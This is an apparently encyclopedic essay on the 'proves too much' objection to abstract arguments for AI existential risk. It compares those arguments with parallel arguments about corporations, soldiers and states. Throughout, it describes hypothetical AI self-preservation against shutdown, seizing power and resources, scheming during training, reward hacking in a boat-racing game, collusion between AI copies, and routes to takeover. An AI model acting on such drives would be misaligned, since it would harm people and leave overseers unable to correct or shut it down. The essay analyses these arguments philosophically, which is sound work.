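# The "proves too much" objection to abstract arguments for AI risk

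## The abstract arguments for AI risk

The "proves too much" objection is a reply to certain arguments that advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity. An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Critics replace AI in these arguments with corporations, people, future generations or ordinary neural networks, and reach conclusions that nobody accepts. They infer that something in the original argument must be wrong. The arguments they criticize rest on a handful of general claims about goals, intelligence and power that a few philosophers and researchers set out between 2008 and 2012, at least a decade before ChatGPT.

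### Any goal, the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom or decency. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such a machine could be far better than any human at physics, engineering and persuasion, and use all of these skills to calculate more digits.

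The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with most views about morality. Bostrom points out that even if there are objective moral facts, a system might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

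In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) support the thesis with a thought experiment. Someone who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would work out how to make a great many of them, even if they found the cubes dull. The calculations are the same whatever the motive. So another mind could act on those calculations directly, without needing a wage or having a family to feed. That mind might do very well on an ethics exam and still keep making cubes.

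According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Some of a superintelligent machine's behaviour might therefore be foreseeable even if it could have nearly any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already described a set of "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. His standard example, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Nothing in that goal counts against theft or killing. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power and money for tutors would improve its play, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks.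 It would resist a change that made it care about checkers as well, because that would mean less chess.

Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. All five would help the pi machine. With more matter and energy, it could build more computers and produce more digits. Humans might switch it off, and they also consist of matter it could use. It may cooperate with people as long as that yields more digits, but it would stop at once if it expected to get more by destroying them.

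Goals that look compatible can still conflict over resources. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each project might fail for lack of energy, so the two people are probably rivals.

How many resources an agent would acquire depends on how hard they are to get. Bostrom argues that once a superintelligence can build self-copying space probes, it can acquire resources so easily that even a modest goal sets no natural limit on how much it would take. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could still use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as no other action would serve its goal better. The argument applies most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents that lack the technology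 to expand easily, or that compete with others of similar power, may find that expanding isn't worthwhile.

### Why the goals would probably be bad

Orthogonality and convergence do not settle how bad a powerful AI's goals would be for people. Yudkowsky gives one influential answer in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality. This claim is called the fragility of value. Human values have many parts, and losing a single part can ruin the result. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible moment and replay it until the end of time.

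A second answer comes from counting. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject that first appeared on MIRI's website, puts it this way: most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and most of the states of the world it might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. Nobody has a list of possible goals, so the "count" is really a judgement about proportions. People need a narrow range of temperatures, a breathable atmosphere and farmland that nobody has covered with computers, and few goals picked without regard to people would leave all of that alone. The step from "most possible goals are bad" to "the goal we get will probably be bad" then requires a further assumption, that whatever process settles the goal does not strongly favour the good ones. (A narrower argument of the same shape counts the goals that would lead a system to scheme,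 that is, to behave well in training in order to pursue other ends later.)

### Grace's three steps

Writers on AI risk have often left readers to work out how these claims form an argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* never carefully formulates the case for its suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome. Others have since tried. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Carlsmith (2021) uses six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The version by Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, has three steps. She wrote it down to look for flaws in it, but it states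 fairly and explicitly what the argument's defenders believe.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights".
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be capable of taking control of it from humans.

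Grace gives three reasons for the first step. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable because a customer can specify an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. The third reason comes from what the field calls coherence arguments. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, but with less money. It therefore has reason to make its preferences consistent, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals may come to pursue them more strictly as it does so. The limiting case is a utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

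Most of the theses support step two. Nobody knows how to give a machine goals that exactly match human ones. Goals that are close to ours may be little better than goals that are far from them, because of the fragility of value and because most goals bring an incentive to control everything. Bad goals are also easy to find and can be useful for a time. For example, an AI with the sole aim of maximising a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm society. Even if someone found an acceptable goal, there is no known procedure for giving a powerful system that goal and no other. Orthogonality is not named among these reasons, but it counters the reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice its goal was worthless and adopt a better one.

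Grace describes a fast route and a slow one for the third step. A superhuman system might destroy humanity quickly, through weapons or strategies beyond human reach, perhaps after repeatedly improving itself. Or AI systems might gain money, influence and resources faster than people do, because they are more intelligent, until people control little.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a New York Times bestseller, is the best-known recent statement of the case. They write that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. Much of the book argues for step two. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten, their central comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for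 reproduction but produced people who use contraception and join monasteries. Similarly, training an AI to maximise user engagement could produce a system that wants something only distantly related to engagement.

Defenders of the argument differ widely in how sure they are. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 95 to 99%. Carlsmith, working with much the same ideas, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the debate.

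### What makes these arguments abstract

A reader can follow almost everything above without knowing how AI systems are built. The premises are about agents in general, including what it is to have a goal, what helps with most goals, and how large the range of possible goals is. This generality is deliberate. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If we know what its designers intended and trust their competence, we can expect it to have the goals they intended. If we know they copied it from a human brain, we can expect human motives. Without either kind of knowledge, we can still use convergent reasons to predict something about a system, even if we know virtually nothing about its final goals.

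Bales and colleagues also discuss an experimental finding. Researchers trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, reasonably assuming that points went with winning. The system learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. This is evidence of misalignment, which means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. But it is evidence about one training set-up, and someone had to run the system to get it. By contrast, the argument that the chess robot would avoid being unplugged needs no experiment. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional that, he reports, his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends: if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means you play none, you should try to avoid being turned off.

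Abstract arguments are useful because the systems in question do not exist yet, and there might be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. But because these arguments assume so little about machines, they also apply to many other things. Omohundro readily accepts this. He writes that the drives he describes apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, and his examples include committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria.

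Some of the arguments are more abstract than others. Grace's first two steps include claims about what machine learning tends to produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to something like current techniques. The abstract part of these arguments is what would stay the same if the techniques changed.

### Possible, or likely

Each thesis has a weak reading and a strong one, which are easy to confuse. For orthogonality, the weak reading is that a superintelligence with a worthless or hostile goal is possible, and the strong reading is that people are likely to end up with one. Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis is weak ("could in principle"), and he adds in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Elsewhere in the paper he says that a pi-calculating superintelligence would probably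 be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is an engineering claim that orthogonality does not support.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explicitly presents the thesis as a claim that at least one agent with the goal in question exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. One argument it gives is based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million binary digits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for "some mind has this property" to be true. This argument bears only on whether such a mind exists, not on which mind a particular company will end up with. The entry also treats orthogonality as a premise for two conclusions, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail.

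People who use the thesis sometimes conflate its readings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that unfriendly AI is possible from the claims that it is substantially likely and that it is almost certain. In a poll accompanying the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options describing mere possibility. The samples are tiny, and a reader's comment may have swayed the second poll, so the results show little more than that the confusion exists.

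Bostrom's one-sentence statement of instrumental convergence contains both readings. He writes that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it will be rational to pursue it, because the pursuit has downsides and may fail. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

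The amount of power an AI seeks also matters. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that aims to prove theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. An AI that rents more computers has sought power in a small way, but no one is worse off. The strong reading of instrumental convergence has to be that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and will do so at humanity's expense.

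The fragility of value argument also contains two separate claims. The first is that omitting some values, such as boredom, would wreck the future. The second is that the errors training actually makes are of that kind.

The weak readings are useful for rebutting the reassuring idea that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be intelligent enough to be good. But together they show only that catastrophe is possible, which is also true of countless things that nobody reorganises society to prevent. An argument for danger must also establish that catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. The probability need not be 95%, since a 10% chance of losing everything would be reason enough for alarm, but possibility alone does not establish 10% either. That requires premises about the goals future systems will actually have, and about what they would risk and gain by seeking power in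 the situations they will face.

In their supplement *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that orthogonality has no bearing on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another. Their argument that unintended objectives are likely depends on a separate claim, which they defend in the fourth chapter of their book. They argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score, makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil.

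## How the objection works and how it can be answered

The best-known early use of the "proves too much" objection dates from the eleventh century and was aimed at Anselm's argument for the existence of God. Anselm defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that even someone who denies that such a being exists understands the definition, so the being exists at least in that person's mind. But a being that also exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, we could therefore conceive of a greater being, which contradicts the definition. So God must exist in reality.

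In *In Behalf of the Fool*, a monk named Gaunilo replied by describing a lost island, richer and more excellent than any inhabited country. Anyone can understand the description, so the island exists in the mind. Existing in reality as well is more excellent, so if the island existed only in the mind, any real land would be more excellent than it. That would contradict the description, so the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that a man who offered him this proof was probably joking. If not, he did not know whether the man was the greater fool for offering it or he himself would be for accepting it.

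The blogger Scott Alexander gives a shorter example in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). Someone argues that you can't be an atheist because God's existence can't be disproved. Alexander answers that Bigfoot's existence can't be disproved either, so by the same reasoning you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot. He likes this kind of answer because it is quick. Sorting out the assumptions behind a complicated argument might take hours, which is too long for a speaker who has three minutes in a presidential debate.

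### The form of the objection

Gaunilo and Alexander both proceed in five steps.

1. Take the premises of the target argument, meaning the argument under attack.
2. Replace its subject with another one, such as an island for God. The result is a parallel argument, or parody.
3. Derive a conclusion about the new subject by the same reasoning.
4. Observe that this conclusion is false.
5. Infer that the target argument has a false premise, or that its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

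The simplest target argument has a general premise, that everything with feature A has feature X, and a particular premise, that AI has A. The conclusion is that AI has X. Suppose A is having goals and the skill to pursue them, and X is seizing control of the world. A critic who substitutes corporations for AI keeps the general premise and changes only the particular one. Corporations have not seized control of the world, so either the general premise is false or corporations lack A. If they lack A, nothing follows about AI. The critic therefore has to show that corporations have A, which would mean the general premise is false.

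So the objection succeeds under three conditions: the two arguments have the same form, the premises are as credible for the new subject as for the old one, and the conclusion about the new subject is false. André Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, treats these as matters of degree. In his account, a refutation is stronger the more clearly the arguments are parallel, the parallel argument's premises are true or plausible, and its conclusion is neither.

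According to Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, a critic who constructs an argument of the same form must copy the core of the original and vary only what is incidental to it. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British writer on child care, who was answering people who thought group care acceptable for very young children because the children adapt to it. Leach pointed out that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death will also adapt, and nobody concludes that this is good for the girl. The ages and circumstances differ, but both arguments go from "they adapt" to "it is fine". Recognising that step as the core takes judgement, and Govier thinks that even formal logicians rely on such judgement when they decide how to put an ordinary argument into symbols.

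The objection can also fail when the two arguments have the same form, because the parallel argument may have a false premise. One of Alexander's readers suggested that claims about Bigfoot can be tested, for example by examining alleged hair samples and footprints, and that there are no equivalent tests for God. If those tests could show that there is no Bigfoot, the premise "it is impossible to disprove" would be true in the argument about God but false in Alexander's parallel argument about Bigfoot.

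The critic also needs a conclusion that the other side rejects. Juthe describes an argument that active euthanasia is wrong because nobody can guarantee that the patient would not have found life worth living later. An opponent replies that the argument would also rule out passive euthanasia, since a doctor who lets a patient die can't guarantee this either. That reply should trouble only someone who accepts passive euthanasia.

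### A fault somewhere

A successful parallel argument shows that the target argument has a fault, but not where the fault is. Juthe's most instructive example is an argument for a divine ruler of the universe that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated without endorsing. In that argument, what I have most reason to do is always what will make me happiest in the long run. It is also always what morality requires. Without a moral government of the universe, morality and my happiness would sometimes conflict, so there must be such a government. The argument looks valid, and Juthe reports that both Sidgwick and his later critic J. L. Mackie accepted its stated premises.

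Mackie answered with the example of a general who reasons as follows. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, our army will be wiped out unless we withdraw. We must not let it be wiped out, but we must not withdraw either, because that would let down our allies. Therefore the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. The general's conclusion might happen to be true, but it would be absurd to believe it on these grounds, as anyone can see before working out what has gone wrong. According to Juthe, both arguments tacitly assume that what we ought to do can settle a question of fact. He adds that the refutation would work even if nobody could state this hidden assumption.

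People can recognize that an argument is faulty long before they can identify the fault. About seven hundred years after Gaunilo, Immanuel Kant proposed that Anselm had wrongly treated existence as a property that a thing can have or lack, like being omnipotent. Philosophers still argue over whether Kant was right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* notes, Bertrand Russell observed that it is easier to be persuaded that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

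A successful parallel argument does not show that the original conclusion is false. Gaunilo was a Christian, and in the same reply he wrote that he had no doubt of God's existence. He rejected only Anselm's way of proving it. Similarly, a critic who shows that an argument for AI risk proves too much has removed one reason to think AI is dangerous, but would need another argument to show that AI is safe.

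### When the premises are only probable

Anselm offered his argument as a proof, so it is refuted if the same reasoning leads to even one false conclusion. Most arguments for AI risk conclude only that something is likely, so they can rely on principles that have some exceptions. Govier and Juthe both hold that parallel arguments can still refute such reasoning. How much a parallel case should change someone's mind then depends on probabilities.

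Suppose that someone gives a probability of 0.6 to the principle that capable agents with goals of their own usually seize as much power as they can. They then consider such an agent that has turned out to be harmless. If the principle holds, the chance that this agent would be harmless is 0.1. If the principle does not hold, the chance is 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the principle is

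(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14.

A single case has reduced a fairly confident belief to a doubtful one. But suppose that the agent differs from AI in a way that would probably keep it harmless even if the principle were true. Perhaps it has rivals as strong as itself. Then the chance of harmlessness given the principle might be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the calculation becomes

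(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.54 / 0.92 ≈ 0.59.

The belief hardly changes. Both calculations use the same observation and differ only in how close the parallel is. So people who disagree about the force of a "proves too much" objection may agree completely about what corporations or human beings have done, but disagree about whether some difference explains it.

Often nobody is sure whether the difference matters. Someone who gives even odds that it does should use 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9, and ends up with a belief of about 0.44 in the principle. Of that, 0.40 is the probability that the principle is true and the difference matters, and 0.04 is the probability that the principle is true and the difference is irrelevant. So a person who still believes the principle after seeing the harmless case should be fairly sure that something special kept that agent harmless, and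 should ask whether the same thing would restrain an AI.

Adding more cases of the same kind may not help the critic much. If the parallel with AI is close, a second harmless agent reduces belief in the principle from 0.14 to about 0.02. But if there are even odds that both agents are harmless because of some difference from AI that they share, the second agent reduces it only from 0.44 to about 0.41. The critic gains more from one case without that difference than from a long list of similar cases.

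Losing confidence in the principle also doesn't reduce the probability of danger to zero. Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is 0.8 if the principle holds and 0.2, on other grounds, if it doesn't. If the objection lowers confidence in the principle from 0.6 to 0.14, the probability of danger falls by half, from 0.56 to about 0.28. The remaining probability comes mostly from the other grounds.

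### Four replies and their costs

The most common answer, the disanalogy reply, is that AI differs from the subject substituted for it in a way that matters to the conclusion. Sometimes a defender can state this difference as a premise that everybody will accept. Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, compares "the wall is red, so it is not green" with "the wall is red, so it is not crumbling". The second inference is bad, but that doesn't count against the first, which relies on an unstated premise that nothing is both red and green. (Davies notes that this premise needs some hedging, since a wall could have patches of each.) The matching premise, that nothing is both red and crumbling, is false.

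In other cases the added premise is as controversial as the original conclusion. Juthe imagines someone who argues that there are probably no moral principles, because rational people can't agree on what they are. An opponent points out that people also disagree about the exact height of mountains, and nobody infers that mountains have no height. An obvious reply is that we can measure mountains. The argument then becomes that people disagree about moral principles and have no way of checking who is right. The conclusion now depends mostly on the claim about checking, which the original argument did not support.

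Anselm's defenders also have more to prove once they answer the objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* gives the standard reply to the island objection, which is that the qualities that make an island great have no maximum. However much fruit an island has, we can imagine one with more, so the idea of the greatest conceivable island makes no sense. Knowledge does have a maximum, because nobody can know more than every truth. This answers the island objection, but Anselm's argument now works only if every quality that makes God great has a maximum of this kind, and his defenders have to show that. Defending an abstract argument about AI in this way also makes it less abstract. If the defender says that AI differs from a corporation in its speed or its lack of equals, that difference becomes a premise, and the argument applies only to systems that have it.

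A defender can instead accept the parallel argument's conclusion as true, or say that it is less absurd than it looks. The opponent of active euthanasia can decide to oppose passive euthanasia as well. Logic alone doesn't rule this out, because two arguments that succeed or fail together may both succeed. Juthe notes that a parallel argument can vindicate the original argument as well as refute it. People have to decide whether they are more confident that the premises are true or that the conclusion about the new subject is false.

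Anyone who accepts the consequence has a second unpopular claim to defend, and fewer people will listen to the first. Alexander's example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. By similar reasoning, one should hand money to a stranger who threatens some astronomically large harm, however unlikely the threat is (a puzzle known as Pascal's Mugging). Alexander allows that both arguments may be correct, but anyone who would refuse to pay the stranger can reasonably ignore the wager too.

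Another answer is to weaken the conclusion from "certain" to "probable." In the comments on Alexander's post, one reader imagines a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal. Another reader, Eric Rall, replies that bad influences are presumably more common among criminals than among people in general, so the boyfriend's record is evidence even if it isn't proof. Davies makes a related point with two arguments of the same invalid form. "If this is honey, it is yellow; it is yellow; so it is honey" is a poor argument, because many things are yellow. "When it has rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it has rained" is a good one when the courtyard and the street are both wet, because little else would wet them both.

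The defender now has to say how probable the conclusion is, and why this case should follow the general rule and not the exceptions. This reply suits arguments for AI risk better than most, because they don't need a high probability. But the premises must still provide some support for whatever probability the defender names, and a good parallel argument can show that they provide none. Govier discusses a writer who argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. A critic replied that nearly all of them also began by drinking water. Saying that marijuana *probably* leads to heroin would not help, because the evidence supports that claim no better than it supports the same claim about water. The writer needed to compare people who had smoked marijuana with similar people who had not.

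Finally, a defender can deny that the two arguments have the same form. Anselm also did this, complaining that Gaunilo had misquoted him by writing about a being "greater than all other beings" instead of one than which a greater cannot be conceived. The difference matters because the greatest thing that exists might still be less great than something we can imagine. But this reply commits the defender to an exact wording, which a critic can then copy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Gaunilo's objection concerns an island "than which none greater can be imagined", so Anselm's complaint does not apply to it.

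Davies takes the point about form much further and concludes that nobody can prove an argument invalid by comparing it with a bad argument of the same form. Every argument has the form "something, therefore something", including "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain". If sharing a form with a bad argument were enough to make an argument bad, every argument would be bad. He is right that a shared form doesn't show that an argument is bad until we know which of its features matter. Juthe's version avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require the two arguments to have the same logical form, only that each feature the conclusion depends on has a counterpart in the other argument. Critics of AI risk need only the everyday challenge "you might as well argue…", which Davies accepts and which the other side can meet by pointing to a relevant difference.

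### Does the critic assume what is in dispute?

Gilbert, a commenter on Alexander's post, complains that these objections often beg the question. They depend on an analogy, and whether it holds is usually what the two sides disagree about. In his main example, someone argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and a critic replies that, by the same reasoning, marriage is wrong because some husbands beat their wives. Gilbert thinks this comparison fails because treating people as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse of marriage.

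Gilbert has found a real difference between slavery and marriage, but it isn't part of the argument he is defending. The only reason in that argument was that some masters beat their slaves, and some people also beat their spouses. Another commenter rightly concluded that the critic is correct and that slavery is wrong for a different reason, that slaves can't leave. The critic's objection works because the reason given covers both slavery and marriage, even if the two aren't alike in general. Anyone who thinks the argument shouldn't cover marriage can answer by giving a better reason.

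The complaint is fairer when the critic has supplied the general principle. Govier argues in a later paper, *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989), that we should not attribute implausible claims to people without good evidence that they made them. She also observes that no two cases are exactly alike, so whether they are alike in all *relevant* respects is always open to discussion. Critics of AI risk can fairly attribute the general principle to Omohundro, because he applies his drives to companies himself. They have to be more careful with Grace's version, because it also relies on claims about machine learning, and a critic who leaves those out is attacking a different argument.

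Defenders can also abuse their freedom to point out differences, since any two things differ somehow. Juthe discusses a Swedish newspaper editorial about a proposal to expand the government's power to monitor internet use. Supporters of such measures often say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. The editorial asked why, in that case, most of us lock the door when we use the toilet. A supporter could answer that toilets and the internet are different. Juthe therefore recommends using the locked door as a counterexample to the general claim that whoever has nothing to hide should not object to being watched. The supporter then has to revise the claim and say which difference matters. If the new version makes an exception for "natural needs", the critic can ask why a private conversation doesn't count as one.

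## Corporations and states

Corporations pursue goals, do things no individual could do, and have existed for centuries without ending humanity, which makes them an obvious substitute for AI in these arguments. Grace made this substitution in her own three-step summary of the case for AI risk and changed little else. The revised argument implies that corporations will probably ruin the future. Hardly anyone believes this, so she counts it as an objection to the original argument.

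### The argument with one word changed

Applied to corporations, her first step is that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. The economic reason applies easily, because a company that works out for itself how to make a profit is worth more to its owners than one that waits for orders. The reason from coherence applies too. A firm whose departments undo one another's work loses money, so its managers have reason to make the departments' decisions consistent.

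Applied to corporations, the second step of the argument implies that the outcomes they aim for would be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Companies pursue stand-ins for what people value, such as revenue. If slightly wrong goals are as dangerous as the original argument implies, revenue is a terrible goal. Grace's own example, an AI that only maximises a company's revenue, barely changes when a corporation replaces the AI.

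The third step is that corporations with bad goals could take control of the future from humans, quickly or slowly. Grace defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Aircraft companies routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do, so corporations seem to meet this definition.

Grace says that a couple of pieces don't carry over to corporations but that they don't seem integral. The obvious candidates are her two reasons about machine learning, since nobody trains a corporation by gradient descent. One is that training may produce goal-directed systems by accident. The parallel doesn't need this reason, because corporations are goal-directed anyway. The other matters more: training tends to give systems goals that differ from the ones their makers trained them on. A company's founders choose its purpose, hire people to carry it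 out and can read the minutes of its meetings. If AI systems acquire goals that nobody chose and nobody can easily inspect, the second step has some support for AI that it lacks for corporations.

Grace agrees that her parallel argument identifies real problems. Corporations seek power, and their goals differ from human goals. But the goals overlap enough that many people are broadly glad corporations exist, and other organised groups of people mostly contain the damage. She thinks a world with superhuman AI might look much like this.

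Grace also anticipates the reply that corporations differ from AI in ways that make them safe. They may be safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, because they aren't intelligent enough to destroy the world, or because they aren't coherent enough. Any of these explanations may be true, but none is part of the original argument. She therefore asks defenders to write the difference into the argument, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

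It is fair to ask how AI systems differ from corporations, but each answer narrows the argument or gives its defenders more to prove. If corporations are safe because of the people inside them, the argument covers only AI systems that can do without human cooperation, and today's systems depend on people to run power stations and repair data centres. If corporations aren't intelligent enough, "superhuman" has to mean much more than "somewhat more capable than the best human", and defenders have to say how much more. If the difference is coherence, they need evidence that AI systems will pursue their goals more single-mindedly than a company whose shareholders want profit.

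### A threshold that corporations can't reach

Defenders of the argument replied to Grace in 2022 that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company can outperform any individual, but even one with two million employees would contain only about one in every four thousand people alive. Exceptionally good coordination might make up for small numbers, but employees only partly share their company's aims, and getting them to work together takes a lot of effort. Developers can expand an AI system by adding computers or running more copies, so its abilities may grow far beyond a company's limits.

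Benkard, a blogger, adds that people inside a company communicate slowly. Neurons simulated on a computer could exchange signals much faster than employees exchange emails, and he argues that a large enough difference in speed becomes a difference in kind. The economist Robin Hanson is less sure that AI would escape the problem. In a passage that appears in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a post about his views, he writes that a greatly improved system would also have to manage its "now-enormous internal coordination problems".

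The two sides disagree about why large organisations are hard to run. If the cause is that people talk slowly and want different things, a million copies of one AI system could avoid most of the difficulty. If the cause is size itself, the copies would still have to divide up the work, combine the results and catch mistakes that all of them are prone to make. Both causes probably operate in real companies, and it isn't possible to separate them by studying companies, because every company so far has consisted of people.

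The defenders also amended the argument. Grace's version concerns systems somewhat more capable than the best human, and it is unclear how dangerous those would be. In the amended version, people keep building more capable systems until some of them could take over the world. They do this because some of their aims are very difficult, such as preventing all diseases, and because competition makes easy aims difficult. A political party might win an election with an AI that places advertisements well, but once its opponents have a similar system, the party needs a better one. Eventually people will want things that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and a system that could achieve them would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

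This satisfies Grace's demand, because the argument now includes the premise that AI will differ from corporations by passing a threshold they can't reach. Someone who accepts this premise would have expected corporations to be fairly harmless, so the record of corporations is hardly any evidence against the amended argument. But that record is also no evidence for the premise, which is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

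Grace's essay partly answers the forecast. Customers dislike harmful side effects, so demand may favour AI systems that stop short of the dangerous kind. The defenders agree that people probably won't build systems they know will end badly, but they worry about cases in which people don't know. The harm might be hard to notice, or a method of controlling AI might work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

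### One soldier against the world

A commenter soon found a parallel to the amended version. For much of history, a sword and shield made a soldier only slightly more capable than a civilian, and a few civilians together could defeat a soldier. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made individual soldiers far more powerful, and weapons are still improving. By the defenders' reasoning, a single soldier will eventually be powerful enough to take over the world.

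As the commenter pointed out, this isn't completely fanciful. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, who also benefited from a civil war, an epidemic and local allies. A much smaller modern force could probably defeat an army with Inca weapons, but no soldier today could take over even a small city alone.

The argument fails because a soldier with modern weapons, who could beat the armies of 1500, has to fight the armies of today, which have modern weapons too. The power needed for conquest has risen along with the power available. The amended argument for AI risk is open to the same criticism. Some possible AI system could take over the world of 2022, but it doesn't follow that any system will be able to take over the world in which people build it. By then people may be better at controlling AI, and may have other AI systems to help them.

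So the commenter has refuted the inference from "AI will keep getting more capable" to "AI will eventually be able to take over". Defenders can still argue that AI will improve faster than the defences against it, and weapons may be a poor comparison. A general can give every soldier a better rifle without worrying that the rifles will turn against the army. But people who rely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems have to know that their own are trustworthy, which the argument for AI risk gives reasons to doubt.

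Conspiring may also be easier for AI systems than for soldiers. Soldiers come closest to seizing the world when they stage a coup, which requires many people to agree in secret. Each has reason to wonder whether colleagues willing to betray the government will keep their promises to fellow plotters. The commenter thought the dispute depended largely on whether AI systems would collude by default. Copies of one system have more in common than any two officers, though they too would find it difficult to coordinate secretly.

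The defenders conceded that they hadn't dealt well with this objection, but they still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. The commenter doubted that AI would go from manageable to overwhelming in less than six months, but feared that society might adapt too slowly even if it had years. The remaining disagreement was mainly about speed, which the history of soldiers does little to settle.

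The parallel is also weaker if the danger is destruction rather than conquest. An AI with no use for survivors wouldn't need to rule them. The leader of a state with a large nuclear arsenal can now kill a hundred million people by giving an order, which nobody could do in 1500, although that leader still couldn't rule the world.

### States as the better comparison

Another reply to Grace is that she should have compared AI with states. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. If the greatest risks from AI will come from the most powerful systems, the relevant comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, and their record is worse than that of corporations. Governments have built large nuclear stockpiles and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on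 great numbers of people. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, but changes in technology might end both of these reassuring patterns.

Corporations may owe their good record to governments. A government wouldn't allow a company to keep its own nuclear weapons, and some companies might keep them if they could. Powerful governments may also hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. This reply describes a second Earth where people have never formed groups larger than a family and are wondering whether big organisations would be dangerous. It would be a mistake to advise them based on our experience with corporations alone.

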